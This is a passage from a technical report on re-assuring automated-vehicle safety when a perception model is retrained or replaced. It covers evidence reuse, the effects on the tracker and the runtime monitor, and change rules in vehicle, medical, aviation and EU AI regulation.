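Another option is to keep the old detector and add the segmentation network beside it, so that the car brakes if either one finds a person. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, treat this kind of addition as one of the best grounds for claiming improvement. As long as the addition does not slow or block the old detector, the new system misses a person only where the old one would also have done so, and there are no negative flips. The old record on missed pedestrians therefore still counts, but the record on ghost braking does not, because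 the car now brakes for false detections from either network.

### The same system somewhere else

The environment can change while the system stays the same. IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues describe the objection that this rule is too strict, because a small change makes old evidence less relevant but rarely worthless.

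Their example is an automated vehicle that has driven in city A and is about to start in city B. The company wants 95% confidence that fatal events occur no more than once in 100 million miles. Before testing, it is 90% confident that in each city the vehicle meets a goal a hundred times stricter. If the company ignored the evidence from city A, the vehicle would have to drive 75.5 million miles in city B without a fatal event to reach 95% confidence.

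Miles in city A can reduce the miles needed in city B, in some cases to zero, but as the record in A grows further, the miles needed in B rise again without limit. This happens because a very long perfect record suggests that the vehicle is almost perfect in A, and the company's stated beliefs allow for the vehicle being much worse in B in exactly that case. Stronger confidence that B is no harder than A may not help either, since raising it made no difference as long as it stayed below the 90% confidence in the goal.

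The belief that a new environment is no harder than the old one can also be wrong. Littlewood and colleagues cite the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5 because they believed this. The first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996.

### A truck's weights and German road signs

Hawkins reuses both a network and a set of images in the road-sign example for a vehicle on UK roads. Training starts from the weights of a network previously used in an automated truck. The justification is that the two vehicles meet driving scenes similar enough for the old weights to speed up learning without compromising the safety requirements.

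Similar scenes are a good reason to save time by starting from the truck's network. That choice needs little more support, because the team trains the network further and then tests the result. Only the new tests can show that the finished model meets its requirements, and Hawkins does not count the truck's test results as evidence. The team should also find out which images trained the truck's network. If any of them are in the verification data, the test is no longer independent, even if people outside the development team assembled that data.

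The images come from roads in Germany, and the reuse needs more justification here because the team uses them to judge the model as well as to train it. Hawkins checks them against the data requirements:

| Requirement | How the example justifies the German images | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the vehicle's own camera | The camera performs comparably and the resolution is identical | Whether the camera was mounted in a similar position |
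| All signs are ones found on UK roads | The team removes images of signs that the UK does not use | UK signs that Germany does not use |
| Each UK sign has the same number of samples | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and uses fewer speed-limit images | Whether the model can tell the merged signs apart |

The first gap is the camera's mounting position. Hawkins's note on this requirement lists it as part of what makes images representative, but the check covers only the camera's performance and resolution.

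The second gap, the missing British signs, is more serious because deleting German signs does not fill it. The German set has 43 classes and the UK regulations define far more signs, so the images cannot meet the third requirement as written.

The checks do not cover two other differences. Britain drives on the left, so the signs nearest the car tend to stand on the other side of the image. British speed limits are also in miles per hour. A German "50" and a British "50" can look almost the same, and a detector may label both correctly, but software that reads the British limit as kilometres per hour will hold the car to 31 mph on a 50 mph road.

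German images are reasonable for training, and for testing on signs that look alike in Germany and the UK. To support the claim that the detector works on UK roads, the team needs verification images from UK roads. Hawkins does make good use of older experience by including in the verification data combinations of conditions that earlier automated vehicles handled poorly. Such cases are worth testing whichever model the team uses.

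### SMIRK's borrowed requirements

A safety case can also reuse numbers from another. Borg and colleagues adapted SMIRK's performance requirements from an earlier study of pedestrian detection at crossings, and took the 93% accuracy threshold from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They justify the requirements by fitting them to SMIRK's own ODD, and the threshold by testing it in the simulator.

It is sensible for a new team to reuse the form of an earlier team's requirements, because it is then less likely to forget missed people, position errors or runs of misses. The numbers need separate justification because they depend on the vehicle. SMIRK allows at most one miss in nearly every sequence of five images. At ten images a second, a car covers 6.9 metres during such a sequence at 50 km/h, but 9.7 metres at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h. The same rule therefore allows the faster car to travel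 farther during a miss.

The simulator tests do not justify the 93% accuracy threshold. They used the complete component, which scored 94.4%, so they do not show how the car would behave with one that only just reached 93%. The figure comes from an example in a guidance document, whose author was showing how to write a requirement and knew nothing about SMIRK's brakes or roads. To test the threshold, the team could add artificial misses until accuracy fell to 93% and then check whether the car still braked in time. They would need to try both scattered and consecutive misses.

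Settings inside the software may also stop being valid when the model changes. SMIRK's detector reports a pedestrian when its confidence reaches 0.448, a value the team chose for that model. A retrained network may give the same score to much weaker detections, so the team has to choose the value again after every retraining, even if the requirement stays the same.

### A short test for old evidence

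Before an old result supports a claim about a new model, the team should be able to confirm four things.

1. **The meaning of failure is the same.** The old and new tests must count the same event, with the same threshold. The simplest check is to apply the new scoring rule to the old model's stored outputs. If that is impossible, as with boxes and pixel labels, only results for the whole vehicle can carry over.

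2. **The input distribution is the same.** Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, stress that reliability depends on how people use the software, which engineers describe in an "operational profile". If only the mix of conditions has changed, the team can reweight the old results, provided it has a separate error rate for each condition. Reweighting cannot supply a figure for a condition that the old tests never covered, such as snow.

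3. **The labels are the same.** This includes the list of classes, the rule for drawing boxes or masks, and what the receiving software takes each label to mean. Relabelling a small sample under the new rules will usually expose a difference.

4. **The dependence between errors is unchanged.** The team should compare the longest run of misses in each approach for the old and new models, and sort the negative flips by person, place and weather. Longer runs invalidate the old crash calculation, even if the miss rate has fallen.

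## Rechecking the tracker, the planner and the runtime monitor

A replacement model can meet its own requirements and still make the car less safe, because engineers tuned the surrounding software to the old model. The tracker's settings suit the gaps in the old model's detections, and the planner reads values that the old model supplied. The runtime monitor, which checks the model's inputs or outputs and can reject them, may catch the old model's typical errors but miss the new one's. The team has to recheck all this software, even if none of it changes.

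### What the tracker and the planner assume

Suppose a team replaces a detector with a semantic segmentation network. To avoid rewriting the tracker, the team adds software that groups pedestrian pixels into patches and draws a box around each patch. The tracker still receives boxes, so the program runs without an error message, but several values now mean something else.

| Value | From the detector | From a patch of pixels | What can go wrong |
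|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the box | The whole body, if the labelling rule requires it | The visible part only | A person 20 metres away whose legs are hidden seems to be 40 metres away |
| Number of boxes | One per person | One per patch | Two people count as one |
| Confidence | One score for the box | A summary of many pixel scores | The old braking threshold no longer fits |
| No box | The detector found nobody | The patch was too small, or it joined another | The tracker treats both cases as a missing person |

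The confidence score depends on how the new software combines the pixel scores. If 40 pixels score 0.95 and 20 score 0.5, the average is 0.80 and the maximum is 0.95. A planner that requires a score of at least 0.85 to brake would brake if the software reported the maximum, but not if it reported the average.

The nine-miss limit in the stopped-car tracker handles only missing boxes, but a mask can also shrink, split or merge with its neighbour. If two people cross side by side and their masks merge, the tracker may assign the merged mask to one person's track and count misses for the other. At ten frames a second, it would then delete the track of a person in plain view after 0.9 seconds. When the two people separate, that person's new track has no record of their speed.

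The merge can also disturb the surviving track. If the two people's centres are half a metre apart, the centre of the patch jumps 25 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which looks like a sideways speed of 2.5 m/s. Flickering could make the tracker keep a false track indefinitely, because a false patch that appears in one frame out of nine never produces nine misses in a row.

### When a better controller weakens its monitor

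If the controller creates one hazard every 100 kilometres and the monitor deals with 75% of them, the car crashes every 400 kilometres. Halving the number of hazards doubles that distance only if the monitor's coverage, meaning the share of hazards it deals with, stays the same.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested that assumption in the CARLA driving simulator. They took a neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands and saved five versions of it at different stages of training. The monitor uses a separate lidar sensor and software without machine learning, and it brakes if the car comes too close to an obstacle.

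Each version drove the same 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds. When a trip without the monitor ended in a crash, the researchers replayed the same driving with the monitor on. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the hazard at all.

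The table averages their results over the four levels of traffic.

| Version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.174 |

Version 5 was the safest controller on its own, but with the monitor the car crashed less often under version 2 at every level of traffic. With twice the usual number of vehicles, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 when neither had the monitor, and 18% more often when both did. Version 5 had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, and the remaining hazards were harder for the monitor.

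A team that measured coverage with version 2 and assumed the same coverage for version 5 would expect 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual rate was 0.174.

Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur and do not estimate how common it is. Their simulated car was far worse than any real product, and they give no margins of error. The experiment's design also prevented the monitor from causing crashes, for example by braking needlessly in front of another car. The monitor helped every version, so the results do not support removing it.

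### How far this applies to perception

The study tested driving control and did not measure perception errors separately. Its reasoning still applies to perception errors because it depends only on the mix of errors. Suppose an old detector makes 100 dangerous errors over a certain distance. Of these, 80 are people missed in fog, and the monitor catches 90% of them. The other 20 are people missed at the edge of the image, and the monitor catches 20% of them. The monitor therefore lets through 8 + 16 = 24 errors.

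A new detector makes 20 dangerous errors in fog but 30 at the image edge, for a total half that of the old detector. The monitor misses 2 of the fog errors and 24 of the edge errors, so 26 reach the planner, slightly more than before, and the monitor's coverage falls from 76% to 48%.

The lidar monitor worked the same way whichever controller was driving, but a perception monitor may read the model's boxes, scores or internal values. Replacing the model can then change how well the monitor detects even a familiar error. A change of task also introduces errors on which the monitor has not been tested, such as one person split into two patches. The study compared only training stages of one controller, so it gives no estimate of how large these effects would be.

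### Scoring a monitor by errors or by accidents

Guerin and colleagues evaluate monitors with three measures. Safety gain is the amount of hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the amount that remains, and availability cost is the loss of useful operation. The first two add up to the hazard without a monitor.

The results of testing a runtime monitor depend on what counts as a hazard. In the simplest scheme, testers check in each frame whether the monitor raised an alarm when the model was wrong. Safety gain is the share of frames with a caught error, and availability cost is the share with a false alarm. In another scheme, testers run the whole vehicle and count accidents and lost driving time.

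Guerin and colleagues applied both schemes to their simulated car, which brakes for a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare. The monitor stopped the car if image contrast fell too low or a box appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

| What testers counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
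| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

One reason for the disagreement is that a monitor can catch many harmless errors and still miss the few that matter. False alarms also add up over a run. In this simulation, runs lasted up to 220 frames, and a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Even a monitor with one false alarm per 1,000 frames would stop the car in about 20% of 220-frame runs, if the alarms were independent.

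Some researchers instead test whether a monitor recognises disturbed or unfamiliar images, regardless of whether the model gets them wrong. This is a poor test after a model change, because the score does not depend on the model and would stay the same even if the new model failed on completely different images from the old one.

### A monitor that learned one detector's weaknesses

Salvi and colleagues built a monitor from "fuzzy" rules, which let an image belong partly to several groups of conditions. They trained it on 6,127 road images to predict when a YOLOv5 detector would miss an object. Its inputs were weather, road type, time of day and image properties such as blur, brightness and contrast.

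The method found ten groups of conditions, described by rules that an engineer can read, and marked two groups as unreliable. One of the two was dark images of city streets at night in clear weather. The researchers used the rules to exclude both groups from the ODD. They then tested several monitors on images inside the new ODD, counting only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car.

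| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

The fuzzy monitor raised few false alarms, but its safety gain of zero means that it caught none of the hazardous misses. This does not support Salvi and colleagues' conclusion that the monitor protects the car with little loss of availability. The result is uncertain because there were only about 11 such misses, and a monitor that catches a quarter of them on average would still let all 11 through about 4% of the time. The neural network caught 85% of the misses, but it also rejected good outputs in 77% of all images, so it did little better than frequent random alarms would.

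In the table, safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057. The monitors may not all have run on the same images, which makes close comparisons unreliable.

The readable rules are still useful for finding conditions to test, but they describe where one detector failed. Salvi and colleagues designed the method so that a team can continue training the monitor when the detector changes. For a segmentation network, the team would have to define a miss before learning the groups again. The two exclusions from the ODD would also need new evidence.

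### Unusual images and wrong outputs

Many monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the model's training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides these monitors into filters, which are part of the perception model, and wrappers, which are separate from it. A team that replaces the model also loses the filter but can keep a wrapper, although according to the review, wrappers are often specific to one model too.

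A runtime monitor that looks only for unusual images can miss dangerous errors, because a model can also fail on ordinary scenes. It may flag unfamiliar scenes that the car could handle safely. In one of the review's examples, a road-sign detector fails to learn a particular sign because its developers chose training settings that gave the best overall score. The monitor may let that error through. Nor would it flag an ordinary image of two pedestrians, even if a segmentation network shows them as one patch.

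The review gives no overall success rate for these methods, but it cites two results that matter when a model changes. In a comparison of several methods for scoring a model's uncertainty, none was best across all datasets and models. In a test of 20 detection methods, errors in the training labels made the methods worse at recognising unfamiliar images, in ways that were hard to predict. A team that converts its labels from boxes to masks should therefore retest any monitor that learns from those labels.

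Hodge and colleagues also criticise researchers who treat a monitor's accuracy as a measure of safety, since failing even 1% of the time can cause serious hazards. They recommend setting a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a stated detection rate. For a perception monitor, the team should set that requirement for each dangerous type of error, because the average can look acceptable even if the monitor never catches one type.

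### SMIRK's anomaly detector

Switching to a segmentation network would change the input to the anomaly detector in the SMIRK braking system, even though the camera and the road stay the same. The anomaly detector examines the contents of the object detector's bounding box, so the team would have to cut out the region around a patch of pixels instead.

An adult 40 metres away is about 40 pixels tall in SMIRK's images. If the network labels only the upper 60% of the body, the labelled region is 24 pixels tall, and the software stretches a head and torso to the height of a whole person. The anomaly detector may then reject a real pedestrian as unfamiliar.

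Borg and colleagues set the rejection threshold at a reconstruction error of 0.004, roughly the value at which the number of rejected validation samples equalled the number of true outliers. The new regions will produce different reconstruction errors, so the team has to choose the threshold again.

SMIRK's rule for rejecting pedestrians detected in mid-air also needs to be checked. In the same example, the patch ends 70 centimetres above the road, so the rule could reject the person if it uses the lowest point of the detected region.

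The false detections also change. A segmentation network might label a patch of grass or asphalt as a person, rather than mistaking a simple shape for one. A plain surface can be easy to compress and rebuild, so its reconstruction error may be low enough to pass the monitor. Only a test on the network's own false patches can show whether the monitor rejects them.

The anomaly detector cannot catch missed pedestrians, whichever model the team uses, because it runs only after the model has reported a pedestrian. The safety case therefore cannot count it as protection against a segmentation network that labels a person as background.

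### The checks, in order

The team should begin with the cheapest checks, since their results can change the settings that later tests depend on.

1. **Interface meanings.** For every value that passes between components, the team writes down its unit, its meaning and what the receiving software does when it is missing. It then feeds perfect pixel labels from a simulator through the new grouping software into the old tracker and planner. If the car misbehaves, the network's errors cannot be the cause.

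2. **Timing.** The team measures the delay from the camera to the brake command on the final hardware, including the time needed to form patches. SMIRK's median processing time was 22 milliseconds, but the slowest frames matter more. A pedestrian running at 4 m/s moves 40 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which would use up most of SMIRK's 50-centimetre limit on position error.

3. **Tracker settings.** The team records the new output over complete approaches and measures how long gaps last and how often patches split or merge. It should set time limits in seconds, so that a new frame rate doesn't change them. It also needs a rule for two tracks that match the same patch.

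4. **Monitor coverage.** The team collects the new model's dangerous errors, sorts them by type and counts how many of each the monitor catches. It also counts correct detections that the monitor rejects, separately for each kind of person, to reveal cases like SMIRK's construction worker.

5. **Closed-loop tests.** In these tests, the car's actions affect what its sensors record next. The team runs the old and new models through the same scenarios, each with and without the monitor. The runs without it show whether the model has improved, and the runs with it show whether the car has. Small differences take a lot of driving to detect. If crashes are independent, distinguishing 0.154 from 0.174 crashes per kilometre with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 kilometres with each version, and a car that rarely crashes would need far more. If the team then adjusts the tracker or the monitor, it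 has to repeat these tests.

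## What standards and regulators ask for when a perception function changes

A team that has rechecked the tracker, planner and monitor may still need permission to release the new software. Safety standards describe how to manage a change, and an approval authority can stop the product from being sold.

The rules are easiest to compare when applied to two updates of the same car, which has to brake for pedestrians in both cases. In the first, the team retrains its pedestrian detector, which still outputs bounding boxes. In the second, the team replaces the detector with a semantic segmentation network.

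### The road-vehicle standards

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires every change to be analysed, however small. Each change starts with a written request. The team then identifies the affected documents and components and the possible effect on functional safety. Authorised people accept, reject or postpone the change. For a whole vehicle function, the team must also state whether it is new, modified, or unchanged but used in a new environment. An independent reviewer checks that analysis.

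Both updates count as modifications because the braking function already exists. They differ only in the analysis of affected components, because the retrained detector keeps the same interface while the segmentation network changes what the tracker and planner receive.

ISO 26262 also covers "safety elements out of context", which are components that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle, and the carmaker has to check them. A detector's supplier might assume that a tracker will bridge gaps of up to eight frames. If the carmaker's tracker can't do that, either the supplier or the carmaker has to change its product and analyse the consequences. A supplier that moves from boxes to pixel labels has to rewrite these assumptions, because the old ones describe software that reads boxes.

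Under ISO 21448, a developer who modifies a function goes back to the specification and repeats the affected parts of the hazard analysis and testing. Monitoring after release can also restart this work even if the software has not changed, for instance when drivers report a new triggering condition. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the cycle to training data, AI safety requirements and the safety argument. Because the AI safety requirements limit particular output errors, a team that changes the output has to derive those requirements again.

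UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of driverless products, centers on the safety case. The developer has to trace each change through the case and update whatever it affects, and an independent assessor checks the result. Like ISO 26262, UL 4600 allows a supplier to prepare a case for a component based on stated assumptions.

None of these standards has a separate procedure for a change of perception task. They require an impact analysis, but the developer has to notice that pixel labels bring new hazards.

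### Software updates under UN Regulation 156

In countries that use UN type approval, an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it. Regulation 156 covers later software updates. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types in the EU since July 2022 if the manufacturer's updates affect approved characteristics after registration.

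The manufacturer needs a certificate for its update process, which lasts up to three years. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the Spanish edition of the regulation, lists what the process must establish for each update:

- which other systems depend on the updated one
- whether the update affects an approved system, including any parameter used to define or approve it
- whether it adds, alters or enables a function
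- whether entries in the approval file need changing
- whether earlier test results no longer cover the vehicle
- whether it affects any other system needed for safe operation.

The item about test results matters most for perception, but the regulation gives no criterion for deciding it. If an authority approved the braking function after track tests with one pedestrian dummy, the car with the segmentation network might pass the same tests, because they measure only braking. But repeating them would miss a hazard that the update introduced, because a test with a single dummy cannot reveal that the network merges two people.

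The manufacturer makes this assessment first. If the update affects the approval, the authority decides whether to extend it or require a new one. The authority can also check at any time that the update process still meets the rules.

The RXSWIN, a software identification number, links a vehicle's software to its approval. The manufacturer must change the number when a modification leads to an extended or new approval. Several retrained detectors could therefore share a number if none of them affected the approval. An assessor who wants to know which network is in the car should ask for the configuration record, because UNECE requires manufacturers to document approved systems before and after each update.

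The rules on these numbers are changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) describes a proposed new series of amendments. The site, which summarises UN papers on vehicle rules, also reports that the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted further amendments on software identification and updates in September 2026. A team should check which version applies to its approval.

### How much re-approval should retraining need?

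A UN working paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, rules out learning on the road for regulated safety systems. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer has to validate, verify and assess again before releasing it under Regulation 156. These requirements are the same whether or not the update changes the perception task.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that authorities examine how a manufacturer manages data, model development, testing and changes, so that each model update would not need re-approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This could reduce repeated work when one detector is retrained often. But if the detector's task changed and the manufacturer's process did not recognise the change, the authority might not see the new hazards before release.

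### The UN regulation on automated driving

Regulation 156 covers updates in general, while the new Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle standards forum had approved the first global rules for such systems. The regulation was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, it will be adopted and enter into force when that period ends in late January 2027.

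The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits a change of perception task better than a short list of track tests would, because an assessor who reads the safety case can see that its claims concern boxes and ask what has replaced them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed addition to the official guidance, which would state that each safety case must be tailored to its system and judged on its own merits.

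Regulators are still discussing how large an update must be to need fresh attention from the authority. GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds" and end-to-end AI among the topics for the regulation's second phase. The group responsible is due to hold its first meeting on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Japan has suggested that the group identify the problems end-to-end systems raise, such as the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident, before it decides whether they need their own requirements.

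The second phase may also let a supplier get a driving system approved separately from the vehicle. According to a British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, this could avoid repeated assessments, but requirements would be hard to divide, suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear. In the stopped-car example, requirements would be hard to divide because the number of misses the car can tolerate depends on the tracker as well as the detector.

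The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, likewise cover the manufacturer's safety management, its safety concept and the data it must report from vehicles in use.

In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA enforces those standards afterwards (MEMA, the US vehicle suppliers' association, 2026). Manufacturers do not need an authority to accept a safety case before release. Waymo followed this pattern in its recall for collisions with gates and chains, updating the software before it filed the report. NHTSA is now collecting comments on voluntary guidance, whose possible topics include safety cases and improvements after deployment.

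### Medical devices: changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer seek approval for a plan of future changes when it first submits a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how to do this for devices that use AI. Without such a plan, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. According to MedPath, a change that follows an authorised plan needs neither a new 510(k) (the usual application for moderate-risk devices) nor a supplement to a premarket approval.

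The plan has to describe the modifications, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The methods cover data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. The modifications must be specific enough to test, and the device must keep its intended use.

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible nodules on lung scans for a radiologist to examine. These plans are meant for changes like retraining the software on more scans. Whether they also cover a move from detection to segmentation is less clear and depends on what the radiologist receives.

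If the segmentation network's output stays hidden and the radiologist still sees only a marker, the intended use can stay the same. The change might then fit a plan that describes it and sets suitable tests, but a plan to retrain the existing detector would not cover it. The tests should count nodules found and false marks instead of pixels, and should include touching nodules, which the network could merge.

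If the software shows the outline and reports the nodule's volume, doctors may use it to judge whether the nodule is growing. That is a new use, which the old evidence doesn't cover. For a round nodule 6 millimetres across, an outline drawn a quarter of a millimetre too far out raises the calculated volume by 27%, since (3.25/3)³ is 1.27. A detector's box could be off by the same amount and the radiologist would still look in the right place. This version would very probably need a new submission.

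The FDA encourages manufacturers to ask early whether a modification suits a plan, according to Mondaq. If the modification changes the output, the manufacturer should ask before collecting test data, because the answer determines what the tests must show.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides changes to an approved aircraft design into minor and major ones. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness. An approved design organisation can usually approve minor changes itself, while major ones generally go to EASA for approval.

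EASA's guidance on conventional software treats a change to code at the two highest levels of criticality as major, unless it only alters a parameter within a range already verified. Although a network's weights are parameters, a manufacturer would have a weak case for applying this exception to retraining, because nobody verifies a safe range for each of millions of weights. The guidance is less strict at lower levels of criticality. Whether a change is major therefore depends mainly on how serious a failure would be, and the guidance has no separate category for a change from bounding boxes to pixel labels.

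In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. They address machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA's earlier concept paper on machine learning, issued in 2024, has more to say about reuse. Before reusing a trained model, the applicant should compare the old and new applications for:

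- the model's intended behaviour
- its operational design domain
- the performance required of it
- the documentation available.

Comparing intended behaviour would reveal a change of task even if the aircraft, camera and runway stayed the same. For the no-entry sign warning, a network trained to label every pixel of the taxiway has a different intended behaviour from one that reports a sign. However, the concept paper is non-binding guidance.

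The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, have been jointly developing ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard for machine learning in aviation. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. Even if the standard is published, an authority would still have to accept it as a way of meeting its rules before an applicant could rely on it.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

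The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act's introductory text gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

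Cars are largely outside this rule. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval laws. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Civil aviation, including many drones, has a similar arrangement. The type-approval rules therefore determine what a carmaker must do again when it replaces its detector.

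The rule could apply to a roadside camera system, such as a detector that a city uses to hold traffic at a red light while anyone is still on the crossing. The Act lists AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic as high-risk. If the provider planned for retraining and assessed it at the start, a retrained detector need not count as a substantial modification. An unplanned move to segmentation probably would, even though the purpose is the same, because the declared accuracy and the checks on training data all concern bounding boxes. The provider normally carries out the conformity assessment for this kind of system itself.

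These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's own list and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The crossing camera is on the Act's list, so the earlier date applies to it. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so replacing an old detector could bring the crossing camera under the Act for the first time.

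### The regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers new work | Evidence required | Who decides | Is a change of task treated separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Any change to the system or its environment | Impact analysis, then repeated work where needed | The developer, with independent review | No |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | A changed function, model or data, or a new risk found in use | Repeated hazard analysis, tests and safety argument where affected | The developer | No, but new output errors need new requirements |
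| UL 4600 | Any change that affects the safety case | An updated safety case | The developer, with an independent assessor | No |
| UN Regulation 156 | An update that affects an approved system or function | Records of the assessment and of passed tests | The manufacturer first, then the authority if approval is affected | No |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Thresholds for updates still under discussion | Safety case, safety management and monitoring in use | The approval authority | No |
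| FDA change control plan | A change outside the authorised plan that is significant enough for a new submission | Tests set out in the plan, or a new submission | The manufacturer within the plan, otherwise the FDA | Only if it alters the intended use or falls outside the plan |
| EASA | An appreciable effect on airworthiness; for reuse of a model, a new application | Evidence of compliance; for reuse, a comparison of old and new applications | An approved design organisation or EASA | Partly, through "intended behaviour" in non-binding guidance |
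| EU AI Act (duties postponed) | An unplanned change that affects compliance or intended purpose | A new conformity assessment | The provider, or an outside body for some systems | Only if it alters the purpose or affects compliance |

EASA's concept paper comes closest to distinguishing a change of component from a change of task. The FDA's and the AI Act's requirements concern the use or purpose of the whole product. If a system that brakes for pedestrians switches from boxes to pixel labels, its purpose stays the same, so a team could truthfully report no change of purpose even though many claims in its safety case no longer apply.

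The vehicle rules leave the distinction to the developer, who can write it into the update process that Regulation 156 already requires. A workable rule would require a new perception hazard analysis whenever the kind of output, the list of classes, the labelling rule or the frame rate changes. The team would complete that analysis before deciding whether the update affects the approval.
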